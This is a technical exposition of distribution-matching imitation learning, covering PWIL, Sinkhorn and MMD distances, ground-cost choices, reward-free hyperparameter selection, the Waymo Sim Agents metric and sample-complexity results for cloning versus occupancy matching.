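Suppose a run has T steps and the expert's recordings contain D state-action pairs. All steps count equally, without discounting, so each step is a pile of earth with mass 1/T, and each expert pair is a hole with room for 1/D. A coupling is a table with T rows and D columns, in which the entry θ(i, j) is the amount of pile i that goes into hole j. Each row adds up to 1/T and each column to 1/D. If d(i, j) is the ground cost between step i and expert pair j, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest value of Σ θ(i, j) d(i, j) over all couplings.

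PWIL builds the coupling one agent state at a time. When the agent acts in a new state, the algorithm assigns that state's probability mass to the nearest expert state that still has unmatched mass, and any remainder to the next nearest. It never revises an earlier assignment. The resulting coupling is valid but doesn't always minimize the total distance, so its total distance is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance.

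For example, suppose the expert's two recorded states are at positions 0 and 3 on a line, and the agent visits position 2 and then position 4. The greedy method matches 2 with 3, which leaves only 0 for the agent's second state. The distances are 1 and 4, an average of 2.5. The optimal plan, which minimizes the average distance, matches 2 with 0 and 4 with 3, for an average of 1.5. If the agent had visited 4 first, the greedy method would also have found the optimal plan.

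The cost of row i, written cᵢ, then becomes a reward:

rᵢ = 5 exp(−5 T cᵢ / √n),

where n is the number of dimensions of the state and action together. T cᵢ is the average distance that pile i travels. Dadashi and colleagues measure each dimension in units of the expert's standard deviation. An exact match earns 5, a step that is off by 0.2 standard deviations in every dimension earns 1.8, and a step that is off by a whole standard deviation earns 0.03.

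Because the holes fill up, the agent can't keep collecting the full reward by staying in one good state. Dadashi and colleagues also tried bottomless holes, so that the reward depended only on the distance to the nearest expert pair. Returns fell significantly on Ant, Walker and HalfCheetah. On these tasks, the agent had to stay near the states the expert visited and also divide its time among them as the expert did.

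The reward for a given state changes during a run as the holes fill, but the rule for computing it stays fixed during training because it depends only on the recordings. There is no discriminator to train, and the reward has only two constants to tune (both 5 here).

### Results on six simulated robots

Dadashi and colleagues tested PWIL on Reacher, Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, with one, four or eleven recorded runs. They kept only every twentieth step of each run, except on Reacher, where runs are short. They compared PWIL with behavioural cloning and with discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), a method based on GAIL that needs less interaction with the environment because it reuses old experience. They trained each method ten times on each task, for one million steps, or 2.5 million on Humanoid.

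PWIL reached higher final returns than DAC on Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, similar ones on Walker, and lower ones on Reacher. DAC learned faster on HalfCheetah, Ant and Reacher.

The largest difference was on Humanoid. PWIL achieved an average return above 7,000 from a single recorded run, and the robot ran. Earlier work had treated the task as solved at 5,000, which a robot can reach by standing still. Dadashi and colleagues tried 729 combinations of settings for DAC on this task, and only seven gave an average return above 1,000. GAIL's result on Humanoid, described earlier, took 80 recorded runs and 75 million steps.

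PWIL's results aren't due to the Wasserstein distance alone. Its learning algorithm reuses old experience, and Dadashi and colleagues filled its memory in advance with 50,000 copies of expert state-action pairs, each labelled with the maximum reward. Without these copies, performance fell significantly on Walker and Ant.

Outside a benchmark there is no true return to judge an imitator by, so Dadashi and colleagues also computed the exact Wasserstein distance between each test run and the expert recordings. This distance fell during training for both PWIL and DAC. The greedy upper bound stayed close to the exact distance, so using the bound loses little accuracy on these tasks. With eleven recordings, PWIL ended closer to the expert than DAC on four tasks, about as close on HalfCheetah, and further away on Reacher. The comparison favours PWIL because it was trained to minimise this distance.

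The method that was closer to the expert usually also earned the higher return, but not always. On Walker, PWIL was closer to the expert than DAC but earned about the same return. On HalfCheetah, PWIL was about as close as DAC but earned more.

### A critic, or a softer plan

*Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* uses the other definition of the distance, the largest gap in average reward under any function that changes by at most 1 per unit of ground cost. It trains a neural network r, called the critic, to make this gap as large as possible, and the learner then uses r as its reward. To keep the critic from changing too fast, the method draws a pair x from the agent and a pair y from the expert, and subtracts the penalty

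[r(y) − r(x) − d(x, y)]² / 4ε

whenever the bracket is positive, which happens when the reward rises by more than the ground cost allows. A smaller ε makes the limit stricter.

On nine control tasks, this method approached the expert's return using one recording of about 50 state-action pairs. On Reacher, GAIL needed more than 80 recordings. The paper also argues that the critic is still a valid reward function after training, whereas GAIL's discriminator becomes constant. The theory doesn't guarantee this. Once the two occupancy measures match exactly, every function has a gap of zero, so a constant critic is as good as any other. The evidence is a plot of the rewards over a flat slice through Humanoid's 393 dimensions, in which the critic's reward rises smoothly along the expert's data while GAIL's is almost the same everywhere.

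Training a critic reintroduces the adversarial training of two networks that PWIL avoids. Sinkhorn's algorithm instead computes a transport plan directly, with less computation than an exact solver. It adds a penalty, with strength ε, on plans that concentrate mass on a few pairings. The best plan under this penalty has a simple form, so the algorithm can find it by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a table until both have the right totals.

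According to Zhu and colleagues, the time for exact transport between two sets of N points grows as N³ log N, while a Sinkhorn iteration takes N² operations. For two runs of 1,000 steps, each iteration takes a million operations, compared with several billion for the exact solution. More accuracy requires more iterations, and halving the permitted error quadruples the bound on total work. PWIL needs about T × D distance calculations per run, or 50,000 for 1,000 agent steps and 50 recorded expert pairs. Another approximation, sliced transport, projects the points onto many random lines, because finding the optimal plan on a line only requires sorting.

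The entropy term blurs the transport plan. Suppose a distribution puts half its probability at each of two positions one unit apart. Its true distance to itself is zero, but with ε = 1, Sinkhorn's plan sends 27% of the probability to the wrong position, giving a transport cost of 0.27. With ε = 0.1, it sends less than 0.01%, but small values of ε slow the algorithm down and can cause numerical errors. Zhu and colleagues point out that this bias keeps pushing an agent to change even when it already matches the expert. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for the bias by subtracting half of each distribution's computed distance to itself.

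*Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used Sinkhorn's algorithm to label existing recordings of simulated robots with rewards, based on how closely each run matched one expert run. On a graphics processor, labelling a million steps took only about a minute, and training a policy on them took about 20 minutes. Over nine datasets, the policies' total score was 685.5, compared with 692.4 for policies trained on the true rewards. However, the paper used the true rewards to pick the best run in each dataset as the expert run. Simply cloning the best tenth of the runs by true return scored 666.2.

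*Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances* (Papagiannis and Li, 2020) used the algorithm to train an agent through practice. The reward for each step is minus that step's transport cost under the plan, and the learner receives these rewards only at the end of the run. The ground cost is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between features that a network computes from the states and actions. This network is trained to make the measured distance between the agent and the expert as large as possible, so training is again a contest between two networks.

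The contest was necessary for Papagiannis and Li's method. When they used a fixed cosine distance between raw states and actions, with two recorded runs, the return fell from 3,377 to 265 on Hopper and from 4,665 to −1,644 on HalfCheetah. They suggest that learning was difficult because the same action in the same state can earn very different rewards in different runs. PWIL's rewards also depend on the rest of the run, yet it succeeds with a fixed distance. PWIL uses both a different distance and a different learning algorithm, so the two experiments don't show which difference matters.

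### MMD and the width of the kernel

The maximum mean discrepancy compares distributions without a transport plan or a critic. Kim and Park (2018), in *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding*, replace the short list of features in a classical imitation algorithm with a kernel, and show that imitation then amounts to matching the expert's distribution of states and actions. Up to a constant, the function that best separates the expert's distribution from the agent's assigns each state-action pair its average similarity to the expert's pairs minus its average similarity to the agent's own. The agent can use this function as a reward without training a discriminator.

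Kim and Park describe their method as simpler than GAIL and robust when demonstrations are scarce. Dadashi and colleagues object that, like exact transport, it needs complete runs, and that it has no shortcut like the greedy coupling. They also found that it needed much more practice than PWIL, and they couldn't build a version that reused old experience.

MMD takes account of how far apart two states are, but only over distances comparable to the kernel's width. Suppose an expert always drives at 50 km/h. A steady agent always drives at 55, and an erratic one spends half its time at 30 and half at 70. With a Gaussian kernel, the distances from the expert are as follows:

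| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 (km/h) | 5 | 20 |
| MMD, width 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| MMD, width 5 | 0.89 | 1.22 |
| MMD, width 20 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| MMD, width 200 | 0.025 | 0.009 |

The erratic agent is further from the expert than the steady agent at widths of 5 and 20, but nearer at 0.5 and 200. At a width of 0.5, speeds of 50 and 55 count as no more similar than 50 and 500, so neither agent resembles the expert. The erratic agent's distance is smaller only because it splits its time between two speeds. The reward is also useless to the steady agent at this width, since slowing from 55 to 54 doesn't measurably change it.

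At a width of 200, the kernel gives similar values for every pair of these speeds. When the kernel is much wider than the spread of the data, MMD is approximately the difference between the two means divided by the width. The erratic agent's mean is exactly 50, so MMD barely detects its extreme speeds. A common rule of thumb sets the width to the median distance between data points. This avoids widths that are far too large or far too small for the data, but a single width can still be too large to detect some differences and too small for others.

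In *Variational Adversarial Kernel Learned Imitation Learning*, Yang, Vereshchaka and colleagues instead learn the kernel during training, because a distance chosen in advance may not give the policy an informative signal. This makes MMD more flexible, but the distance then changes as the agent learns, so an evaluator can't compare scores from different stages of training.

### What counts as near

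Everything that a Wasserstein distance detects depends on its ground cost. To compare imitators on an equal footing, Papagiannis and Li measured Sinkhorn distances to the expert with the fixed cosine cost. On Humanoid, with eight recorded runs and an expert whose return was 6,303, the results were as follows:

| Method | Distance to expert | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.336 | 1,462 |
| Sinkhorn imitation | 0.379 | 4,456 |
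| GAIL | 0.386 | 1,249 |
| AIRL | 1.015 | 3,897 |

The clone was nearest to the expert but earned less than a quarter of the expert's return. AIRL earned 62%, even though its distance was about what vectors at right angles to each other would give. On Hopper, the agent with the fixed cost failed, earning 8% of the expert's return, even though it was only 0.036 from the expert, about half the distance of the successful agent with the learned cost. Papagiannis and Li conclude that a distance can be a more reliable measure of imitation than reward, since the aim is to match the expert's distribution. Judging by their figures, a distance seems to need a better ground cost to be more reliable. Cosine distance ignores the lengths of vectors, so it is zero between the expert and an agent whose readings are all twice as large.

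Euclidean distance accounts for length, but it depends on the units. Suppose a walking robot's state consists of its torso height in metres and the speed of one joint in radians per second. A fall lowers the torso by 1 metre, while a harmless wobble changes the joint's speed by 2 radians per second, so the wobble counts as a bigger departure than the fall. If the expert's standard deviations are 0.05 for torso height and 4 for joint speed, dividing by them gives 20 for the fall and 0.5 for the wobble. When Dadashi and colleagues left out this division, PWIL's performance dropped significantly on every task except Hopper.

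Standardising doesn't account for obstacles. Suppose the expert stays at one spot in a room. Agent A stands five metres away in the same room, and agent B stands one metre away on the other side of a wall, a walk of 20 metres. With straight-line distance as the ground cost, the Wasserstein distance from the expert is 5 for A and 1 for B. With walking distance, it is 5 for A and 20 for B. Only the walking distance falls from the start as B goes back and around the wall.

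In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a similar example and point out that methods with a critic often use straight-line distance implicitly. These methods usually limit how fast the critic changes by penalising its gradient, which measures change per unit of straight-line distance. The paper's solution is to learn new coordinates in which straight-line distance makes sense.

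They first let an agent act at random and record 10,000 pairs of successive states, 1% as many as the agent will later see in practice. From these they train a network to predict how often an agent that starts in state s and is heading for a goal z will pass through a third state s₊, with later visits discounted. The prediction has the form

V(s, s₊, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊),

where φ(s) is a list of numbers that describes s, ψ(s₊) is another such list for s₊, and T(z) is a matrix. Two states from which an agent can easily reach the same places should have similar φ. The ground cost between s and s′ is the Euclidean distance between φ(s) and φ(s′). Yang, Yan and colleagues then fix φ and train a critic on pairs of successive states, without needing the expert's actions.

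The table gives scores after learning from one expert run, on a scale where 100 is the level of a reference expert.

| Task | Learned cost | Raw-state cost | PWIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 108.8 | 108.3 | 78.9 | 113.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 90.4 | 86.0 | 20.8 | 88.4 |
| Walker | 106.5 | 62.4 | 84.0 | 106.8 |
| Ant | 90.5 | 40.7 | 105.6 | 117.0 |
| Average | 99.1 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 106.4 |

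The learned cost made little difference on Hopper and HalfCheetah but a large one on Walker and Ant. PWIL still did better than the new method on Ant, but it was much less consistent on the other three tasks.

The benefit was clearest in mazes. In a medium-sized maze, the agent scored 145 with the learned cost and 118 without it. When Yang, Yan and colleagues added a little noise to its starting state, the scores were 143 and −17. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the scores were 35 and 0.03, but SMODICE, which uses f-divergences and needs no ground cost, scored 44.

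The learned cost also doesn't work in every setting. When Yang, Yan and colleagues gave the same coordinates to three other imitation methods, all three scored far lower than their own method, and two did worse than they had without the coordinates. The theoretical argument for the coordinates depends on actions having nearly predictable results. Small amounts of noise in the actions did little harm, but the largest amount cut the average score from 96 to 46.

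A state can also be easy to reach from another without being as good. The bottom of a cliff is one step from the top, but there may be no way back. Euclidean distance is the same in both directions, whatever the coordinates, so it can't be short for the fall and long for the return.

For images, even raw coordinates are unhelpful, since two pictures of the same scene can differ in nearly every pixel. Dadashi and colleagues gave PWIL only video of 25 human demonstrations of opening a door with a simulated hand. They trained a network to reduce each frame to 32 numbers, which were similar for frames from the same stage of the task in different videos. PWIL used the distance between these numbers as its ground cost and consistently learned to open the door, even though the door's position changed from run to run.

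### The same states in a different order

No ground cost between single states can recover the order in which an agent visited them. Suppose a nursing robot starts in a corridor, washes its gripper at a sink, returns to the corridor, dresses a patient's wound at a bed, and returns to the corridor again. A second robot goes to the bed first and the sink afterwards. Both robots visit the same places equally often and do the same things there, but the second dresses the wound with a dirty gripper.

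If the state records only the robot's location, the Wasserstein distance between the two runs is zero, because these methods count all steps equally. If the first robot's full run were the expert's recording, PWIL would give the second robot the maximum reward of 5 at every step. Discounting barely helps, because the total variation distance between the two runs is still only 0.004 with γ = 0.99. Adding "gripper clean" to the state, as described earlier, works if the designer knows that cleanliness matters.

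Zhu and colleagues' survey from October 2026 describes several other remedies, including matching transitions instead of states. This can't distinguish the two robots, because both make the same four transitions once each: corridor to sink, sink to corridor, corridor to bed and bed to corridor.

TemporalOT, a method from 2024, lets each step of the agent's run match only expert steps that happened at nearly the same time. The robots' visits to the sink are two steps apart, so they can match only if the limit is at least two steps. TemporalOT also compares short windows of successive observations instead of single ones. With three-step windows, the first robot's run includes "sink, corridor, bed", which never occurs in the second robot's run.

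Another method, AILOT, compares two states by both where the agent is now and where it will be a fixed number of steps later. It uses learned coordinates similar to those of Yang, Yan and colleagues. With a gap of two steps, it would distinguish "sink, then bed" from "bed, then sink".

All of these require someone to decide how much timing matters. If washing and dressing were 50 steps apart, a three-step window would miss the difference. A strict time limit, by contrast, penalises a robot that does everything in the right order but more slowly than the expert. Zhu and colleagues report that intermediate settings worked best for TemporalOT, since they ruled out many false matches but still allowed modest differences in speed.

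## Imitators and simulated drivers scored without a reward

An imitator's performance depends heavily on its hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a developer fixes before training. Researchers usually try many settings and keep the agent with the highest true return. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), for example, chose the settings with the highest average reward over ten test runs. But a developer who had the true reward function could train on it directly and wouldn't need imitation.

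Without a reward function, the developer could keep the agent that behaves most like the expert. This works only if closeness to the expert predicts return, but the results of Kanervisto and colleagues and of Papagiannis and Li were mixed.

### Choosing among 13,500 imitators

Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, tested this by training 500 agents for each combination of three algorithms and nine tasks, 13,500 in all. The algorithms were behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation (the family that includes GAIL) and PWIL. Five of the tasks used the familiar running and walking robots. In the other four, a simulated hand turned a pen, opened a door, hammered a nail or moved an object.

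The experiment then simulated a developer who can't see the reward. Each trial drew 25 of 100 hyperparameter settings at random, picked the agent that looked best by one reward-free measure, and recorded its true return. There were 100 trials for each measure.

| Measure | What it computes | How well it picked agents |
|---|---|---|
| State divergence | Wasserstein distance between the agent's states and the expert's | best for all three algorithms |
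| Action error | squared difference between their actions, in the expert's states | worse, but sometimes at least 75% of the expert's score |
| Random network distillation | how familiar the agent's states are to a network trained on the expert's | well on the robots, less well on the hand tasks |
| Imitation return | total reward that the imitation algorithm itself computes | poorly, and usually worse than action error |

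When the simulated developer used state divergence to choose both the algorithm and its settings, the chosen agents earned about as much reward as the expert on average in both groups of tasks. State divergence also worked well for deciding when to stop training. Measuring it against held-out demonstrations instead of the training ones made little difference.

The other measures have weaknesses we would expect from the earlier examples. Action error ignores where the agent's actions lead. It also favours cloning over the other algorithms even when cloning does worse, probably because cloning minimises this error. Random network distillation measures whether the agent's states resemble the expert's, but not whether the agent divides its time among them as the expert does. An agent that stands still in one of the expert's states could therefore get an excellent score. The imitation return of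 an adversarial method comes from a discriminator that keeps changing, so returns from different training runs aren't comparable.

State divergence had problems too. On the hand tasks, every algorithm did much worse when the developer chose its settings by a reward-free measure than when the developer could use the true return. Published results that rely on the true return can therefore exaggerate how well an algorithm would do in practice.

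Hussenot and colleagues also checked how well each measure ranks agents by return, and state divergence again did best. For this test they selected agents with returns evenly spread from bad to good. This makes ranking easier, because two robots that run well are harder to tell apart than one that runs and one that falls over.

The distance calculation also has a technical problem. It used Sinkhorn's algorithm with a regularisation strength of 5, on coordinates scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Suppose an expert divides its time equally among positions −1, 0 and 1 on a line. At this strength, a perfect copy of the expert has a transport cost of 0.79, while an agent that never leaves position 0 has a cost of 0.67, so it looks closer to the expert. The states of real robots have many coordinates, which makes typical distances larger and the error less important. The Sinkhorn divergence would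 rank the perfect copy first.

A developer could instead borrow settings from a task whose reward is known, but those settings may work badly on the new task. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert, adversarial imitation scored 1.10 on Humanoid with settings chosen by Humanoid's own reward. With settings from any of the other eight tasks, it scored between 0.06 and 0.31. Hussenot and colleagues found that choosing settings by state divergence worked better than borrowing them, even when they chose the borrowed settings using all the other tasks in the same group.

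State divergence requires running every candidate agent, which is expensive or dangerous with a physical robot. *RACE* (2026) proposes a way to choose among saved versions of a robot's policy without running them.

### Human demonstrations

All the experts in that study were trained agents. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 adversarial imitators while varying over 50 design choices. On two of the hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, they compared demonstrations by trained agents with those by people.

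The reward that corresponds to reverse KL worked best when trained agents gave the demonstrations, and the one that corresponds to Jensen-Shannon worked best when people did. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is because an agent can't match a person exactly on these tasks. The people decided when they had finished, and some took more than 200 steps, while the agent's runs always lasted exactly 200. Unlike reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon limits the penalty for such unavoidable differences.

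People also pause to think, which can make distance a misleading measure of skill. Suppose a person holds still for 50 of 200 steps before opening a door. An agent that opens the door without pausing is at a total variation distance of at least 0.25 from the person. An agent that copies the pauses but fumbles with the handle for the last 20 steps is at a distance of at most 0.1, even though it never opens the door.

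The human data had other flaws. Some people may have stopped just before the door was fully open and so missed the task's highest reward, and some of the hammering demonstrations had such low returns that they were probably failures. An agent that matched these recordings perfectly would fail just as often. Human data were available for only two tasks, so Orsini and colleagues don't draw general conclusions about which divergence is best. They warn that algorithms tested only on synthetic demonstrations may perform poorly with human ones.

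Experiments by Orsini and colleagues also suggest that GAIL's reward helps partly by favouring longer runs. It did much better than the alternatives on tasks where a fall ends the run. This advantage disappeared when they added an "absorbing state", which the agent enters when a run ends early, so that it also receives rewards for the time after a fall.

### Distance from random behaviour

If there is no expert, one might measure how far behaviour is from a bad reference instead. Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, did this for datasets of recorded behaviour. Their Bellman-Wasserstein distance keeps each recorded state fixed and pairs the recorded action a with a random action a′ at a cost of

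Q(s, a′) − ‖a′ − a‖².

Here Q(s, a′) is the return expected from taking a′ in state s and then continuing as the recorded policy would. They compared the distance with an "oracle score", the average performance of seven algorithms trained on each dataset. These are the results for Hopper:

| Dataset | Oracle score | Bellman-Wasserstein distance | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.6 | 21.7 | 0.84 |
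| Medium | 62.2 | 306.4 | 3.10 |
| Medium-replay | 75.9 | 237.6 | 2.38 |
| Medium-expert | 92.8 | 356.8 | 3.36 |
| Expert | 99.8 | 391.4 | 3.61 |

The distance generally rises with the oracle score, but it ranks "medium" above "medium-replay" even though the algorithms learned more from "medium-replay". The average reward ranks the datasets in the same order as the distance, both on this robot and on the two others in the study. On a larger collection of datasets that Asadulaev and colleagues made, the distance correlated better with the oracle score than the average reward did.

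This is only weak evidence for judging behaviour without a reward, because estimating Q requires the recorded rewards. The formula also subtracts the squared difference from the random action, so behaving less randomly lowers the cost, and its rise with quality must come mainly from Q. A distance from random behaviour computed without rewards couldn't distinguish a skilled robot from one that reliably throws itself to the ground.

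### Scoring simulated traffic

Companies that build self-driving cars test their software in simulated traffic, where the other road users need to behave like real ones. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition, run by the self-driving-car company Waymo, to build such simulated road users. Entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded traffic. They must simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second, for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

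Each recorded beginning has only one recorded continuation, so Waymo can't compare two full distributions for the same scene. The score instead measures how likely the recorded continuation is under the distribution of the simulated ones. For a feature such as speed, the calculation has four steps:

1. Collect the road user's simulated speeds, 32 × 80 = 2,560 values, in a histogram.
2. Look up the probability that the histogram gives to each of the 80 recorded speeds.
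3. Average the logarithms of these probabilities and convert the result back into a likelihood.
4. Average over road users and scenes, then combine the features in a weighted average.

Over many recordings, the average negative log-likelihood of a feature equals the forward KL divergence from real to simulated behaviour, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the simulator. The final score isn't exactly a KL divergence, because the log-likelihoods are converted back to likelihoods before being combined, but it also favours simulators that cover everything real drivers might do. One model scored 11% higher when it produced 32 varied futures than when it produced 32 identical ones.

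Even a perfect copy can score below 1. Suppose a recorded car drives slowly for 60 steps and then fast for 20, and the simulated cars do exactly the same. The histogram gives probability 0.75 to "slow" and 0.25 to "fast", so the likelihood is 0.75^0.75 × 0.25^0.25, or about 0.57. Simulated cars that drove fast for the first 20 steps and slowly for the next 60 would also score 0.57, because the calculation doesn't depend on the order of the steps.

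The original challenge had nine features. Collisions and leaving the road each had twice the weight of any other feature. Cornelisse, critiquing the challenge in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, reports larger weights for both.

| Features | Share of score, 2023 | Share in Cornelisse's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration | 36% | 20% |
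| Distance to nearest object, time to collision, distance to road edge | 27% | 30% |
| Collision | 18% | 25% |
| Leaving the road | 18% | 25% |

Waymo's *Sim Agents* rules for 2025 add a tenth feature, whether a vehicle runs a red light.

The next table gives some of the 2023 results. The last column is the average distance between simulated and recorded positions.

| Simulator | Speed | Collision | Leaving the road | Overall score | Position error (m) |
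|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.287 | 0.155 | 50.7 |
| Constant velocity | 0.074 | 0.345 | 0.455 | 0.287 | 7.9 |
| MTR+++ | 0.414 | 0.861 | 0.895 | 0.608 | 2.1 |
| MVTE (winner) | 0.445 | 0.893 | 0.908 | 0.645 | 3.9 |
| Recorded future, copied 32 times | 0.561 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.0 |

MVTE won even though MTR+++ stayed closer to the recorded positions. A driver at a junction may reasonably turn either way, and position error penalises a simulator for simulating both turns.

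Some earlier work pooled the speeds from a whole dataset and compared the pooled distributions with a Wasserstein distance. Montali and colleagues found that such comparisons were not very sensitive. A simulator whose cars stopped at green lights and drove through red ones could match the pooled speeds perfectly. The challenge avoids this by comparing behaviour within each scene.

The copied recording has the highest score in the table but would be a bad simulator. If the car under test brakes unexpectedly, a replayed car behind it will drive into it. The score doesn't reflect this risk because it only compares simulations with what happened. The rules therefore require simulated road users to observe the scene again at every step, and in 2023 the organisers checked this by reading the entrants' reports.

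Scores have since become tightly clustered. On the 2025 version of the metric, Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025* lists a system called SMART-R1 first, with 78.58 out of 100. The top eleven entries, the latest from January 2026, are within half a point of one another. These scores aren't comparable with those from 2023, because Waymo has changed the features and how it calculates them. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

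### Why collisions count separately

A collision makes little difference to the other features. If two cars touch for two of the 80 steps, only 2.5% of the values for "distance to nearest object" change, and those may only move from slightly above zero to slightly below it. Most distance measures therefore give almost the same result for a crash as for a near miss. The collision feature instead records whether each simulated future contains any collision. If the recorded car doesn't crash but eight of its 32 simulated futures contain a collision, the likelihood for this feature falls to about 75%.

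This is the same repair as giving the two sides of a cliff edge a large ground cost, and it also requires knowing in advance where the edge is. Montali and colleagues say the double weight is meant to promote safety. The designers decided that a crash matters twice as much as an unusual speed, much as they would when writing a reward function, and nothing in the recordings implies that ratio.

The collision feature scores how closely the simulated car matches the recorded one rather than penalizing crashes, so if the recorded car crashes, the simulated one scores best by crashing too. Montali and colleagues had good reason not to use the collision rate alone, since simulated cars can reduce it to zero by never moving. Several entrants still wrote code to remove collisions from their simulations. Montali and colleagues note that people would generally prefer this, but that it makes the traffic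 less realistic because real roads have distracted drivers.

When recordings wrongly show crashes, rewarding a simulator for imitating them accurately raises its score for reproducing crashes that never happened. In 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes, Cornelisse found a collision in 4.2% of recorded paths and a departure from the road in 16.3%. Cornelisse argues that the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, since the data show ordinary driving.

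To measure the effect, Cornelisse scored an imaginary driver that copies the recorded people exactly but never collides or leaves the road. It scored 0.72, which would rank 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. The ranking is approximate because the score comes from training scenes and the leaderboard uses test scenes, but a driver with no faults should not rank near the bottom on either set of scenes.

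The feature also doesn't measure how bad a crash is. Cornelisse started with perfect copies of crash-free recordings, which scored 0.82. Adding one collision to each of the 32 futures lowered the score to 0.57, but putting a collision at every step of a single future left it close to 0.82. Only one future in 32 then contains a collision, so with a weight of 25% the loss is about 0.25/32, or 0.008.

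Cornelisse proposes making safety a hard requirement and measuring similarity to human driving separately. This makes sense for judging the software that will drive a car. But if the simulated drivers used to test that software never make mistakes, the tests can't show how the car responds to people who do.

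## How many demonstrations a comparison needs

An evaluator can only estimate an expert's occupancy measure from a limited number of recorded runs, and the share of time spent in each state in those runs differs by chance from the expert's true share. An imitator that matches the recordings closely also copies these chance differences, and it may have to choose different actions from the expert's to do so.

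### A learner that abandons the right action

Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that this can happen in a problem with only two states and two actions, in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022). Suppose there are 100 recorded runs of 100 steps each. A run starts in state 2 with probability 0.1 (in general 1/√N, for N recordings) and otherwise in state 1. In state 2, the action "stay" keeps the agent there, and "toss" sends it to either state with equal probability. In state 1, both actions work like "toss". After the first step, the agent can't change state. It earns 1 for every later step in state 1 and nothing in state 2. The expert always chooses "toss".

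Behavioural cloning solves this problem easily. About ten of the recordings start in state 2, the expert tosses in all ten, and the clone learns to toss.

A learner that matches occupancies can do worse. Suppose 55 of the 100 recorded runs happen to end up in state 2, where 50 would be expected. If the learner always tosses, it ends up in state 2 half the time, so it misses the recorded share by 0.05 at each of the 99 later steps. If it stays whenever it starts in state 2, it ends up there with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, which matches the recorded share exactly. Staying creates a mismatch only at the first step, in the 10% of runs where the expert tossed and the learner stays. The total variation summed over the run is 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 for tossing and 0.1 for staying. The learner therefore stays, even though the expert tossed in that state all ten times in the recordings. The learner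 makes the same choice whenever runs last at least four steps.

The expert earns 49.5 per run on average, and this learner earns 4.95 less. In general, the loss is (H − 1)/(2√N), where H is the number of steps in a run.

An excess of five or more runs in state 2 occurs in about 18% of datasets. A smaller excess does partial damage: with 52 runs in state 2, the learner stays 40% of the time. (The published proof asks for an excess of 20 runs, which happens about once in 25,000 datasets of this size, but its argument already works with five.)

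### Error rates and replay estimation

In the worst case for cloning, every state has one good action, which leads to another randomly chosen good state, and every other action leads to a trap. A clone has to guess in any state missing from the recordings. With |S| states and N recordings, the chance of being in such a state at any given step is about |S|/N, so the chance of meeting one during a run of H steps is about |S|H/N. A wrong guess can lose the reward for the rest of the run, so the expected loss is about |S|H²/N.

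Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case unless it knows how the environment responds to actions. Asking the expert for the right action during N runs of the learner's own, as DAgger does, doesn't help. (These results allow the expert to follow a different rule at each time step.)

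A learner with a simulator can do better by combining cloning with matching. Replay estimation, which Swamy and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. Split the recordings into two halves and train a clone on the first half.
2. Run the clone many times in the simulator, and keep each run up to the point where it reaches a state in which the expert's action is unknown.
3. Use the second half of the recordings to estimate what the expert does from such points onwards.
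4. Add the two parts together and train a learner to match the result.

In the two-state problem, the recordings show the expert's action in both states, so the simulator can generate whole runs. The standard deviation of the share of runs in state 2 is 0.05 with 100 recordings and 0.005 with 10,000 simulated runs. An excess of one standard deviation therefore lowers the learner's reward by about 0.5 instead of 5.

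Replay estimation limits sampling error to runs that reach states where the expert's action is unknown. Such runs have a total probability m of about |S|H/N. Estimating that part of the distribution from N recordings gives an error of about √(|S|m/N) at each step, which adds up to |S|H^(3/2)/N over H steps.

The table shows how many recordings each method needs in the worst case, for 10 states and runs of 100 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step. The counts omit constant and logarithmic factors.

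| Method | Expected loss | Recordings for a loss of 10 | For a loss of 1 | For a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | \|S\|H²/N | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Matching the recordings | H√(\|S\|/N) | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Replay estimation | the smaller of \|S\|H^(3/2)/N and H√(\|S\|/N) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Matching is better than cloning when a rough imitation is enough, and worse when the imitation has to be accurate.

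The rate in the last row comes from MIMIC-MD, an earlier algorithm by Rajaraman and colleagues. It also splits the recordings in two, but forces the learner to copy the expert in every state that appears in the first half. Of the policies that do this, it picks the one that best matches the second half on runs that have left those states. Rajaraman and colleagues conjectured that ordinary matching couldn't achieve this rate, because it may choose a different action even in states where it has seen the expert's. The two-state problem shows that they were right. MIMIC-MD needs a finite list of states and has to solve a hard optimisation problem, though an approximate solution is good enough.

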